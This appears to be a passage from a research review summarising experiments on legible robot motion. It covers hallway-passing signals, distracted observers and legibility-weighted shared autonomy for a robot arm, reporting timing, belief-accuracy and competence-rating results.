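*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested three kinds of robot motion with 18 people, who had to infer the robot's goal to do their own part of the task. The motion was legible, predictable or purely functional, meaning that it only avoided obstacles. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion, while functional motion could harm coordination and make the task less efficient. According to Persiani and Hellström, participants also significantly preferred the legible robot.

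Here people needed to know the robot's goal, which was not the case in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. In those, a person and a slow wheeled robot repeatedly passed each other in a hallway two metres wide, while the person carried coloured stickers from one end to the other. In the first study, 45 people met five versions of the robot. One tried to make clear its destination, the far end of the hallway. Three signalled which side they would pass on, and one gave no signal.

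For each encounter, Goyal and colleagues measured the time from when the two got on course to pass at a comfortable distance to when they were closest. They also asked people to rate the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| Robot's signal | Seconds before closest point | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Side, reinforcing the side that is emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Side, chosen to suit the person | 1.16 | 5.66 |
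| Side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| None | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than not signalling. The person could already tell which end of the hallway the robot was heading for, and the robot conveyed this best by driving straight down the middle, even if someone was in the way. In an OAMDP, destinations would be a poor choice for the set of types Θ, because the planner could convey the true type very well and the observer would still not know which way to step.

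The robot that picked a side at random helps separate the effect of the signal from the effect of politeness. Although it often passed on the less usual side, people settled on a safe course much earlier and walked more smoothly than they did with the robot that gave no signal. But they did not rate it as more competent. The two robots that also adapted to the person got higher ratings, which may reflect getting out of someone's way more than being understood.

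The study also provides no direct evidence that people's beliefs improved, although their movements did. When asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, people gave similar answers for all five versions. Because the question was about the robot's destination, it may have missed what people learned about how it would pass. They may also have simply reacted to having more room.

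A second study repeated three of the conditions with 45 new people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. Goyal and colleagues model a distracted observer as one with a lower β, who should learn less from the same signal. Even so, people settled on a safe course 2.35 seconds before the closest point with the best signalling robot, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. Distraction did not measurably reduce the benefit, although people no longer rated the robots differently.

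The experiments in *Legible Shared Autonomy* measured both beliefs and effort. In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets that were close together, while the software inferred which one they wanted and helped them reach it. Halfway there, the program paused and asked them which target it had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with direct assistance, which is about chance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility, and 99% with a high weight. They also used much less control input in both legible conditions, presumably because they could relax once they saw that the software had inferred the right target.

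Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their control input by 27% but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. For someone with a motor impairment, the reduced input may well be worth the extra time. The researchers did not stop the arm to ask what people believed, since this could have been unsafe.

In the simulation, raising the weight on legibility from moderate to high increased the average rating for intuitiveness from 6.7 to 8.35 out of 10, but the rating for collaboration stayed at about 7. Some people found the more legible assistance too assertive. The experiments did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target. A legible arm would then head clearly for the wrong box, which might help the user notice the mistake sooner but might also make the robot harder to overrule.
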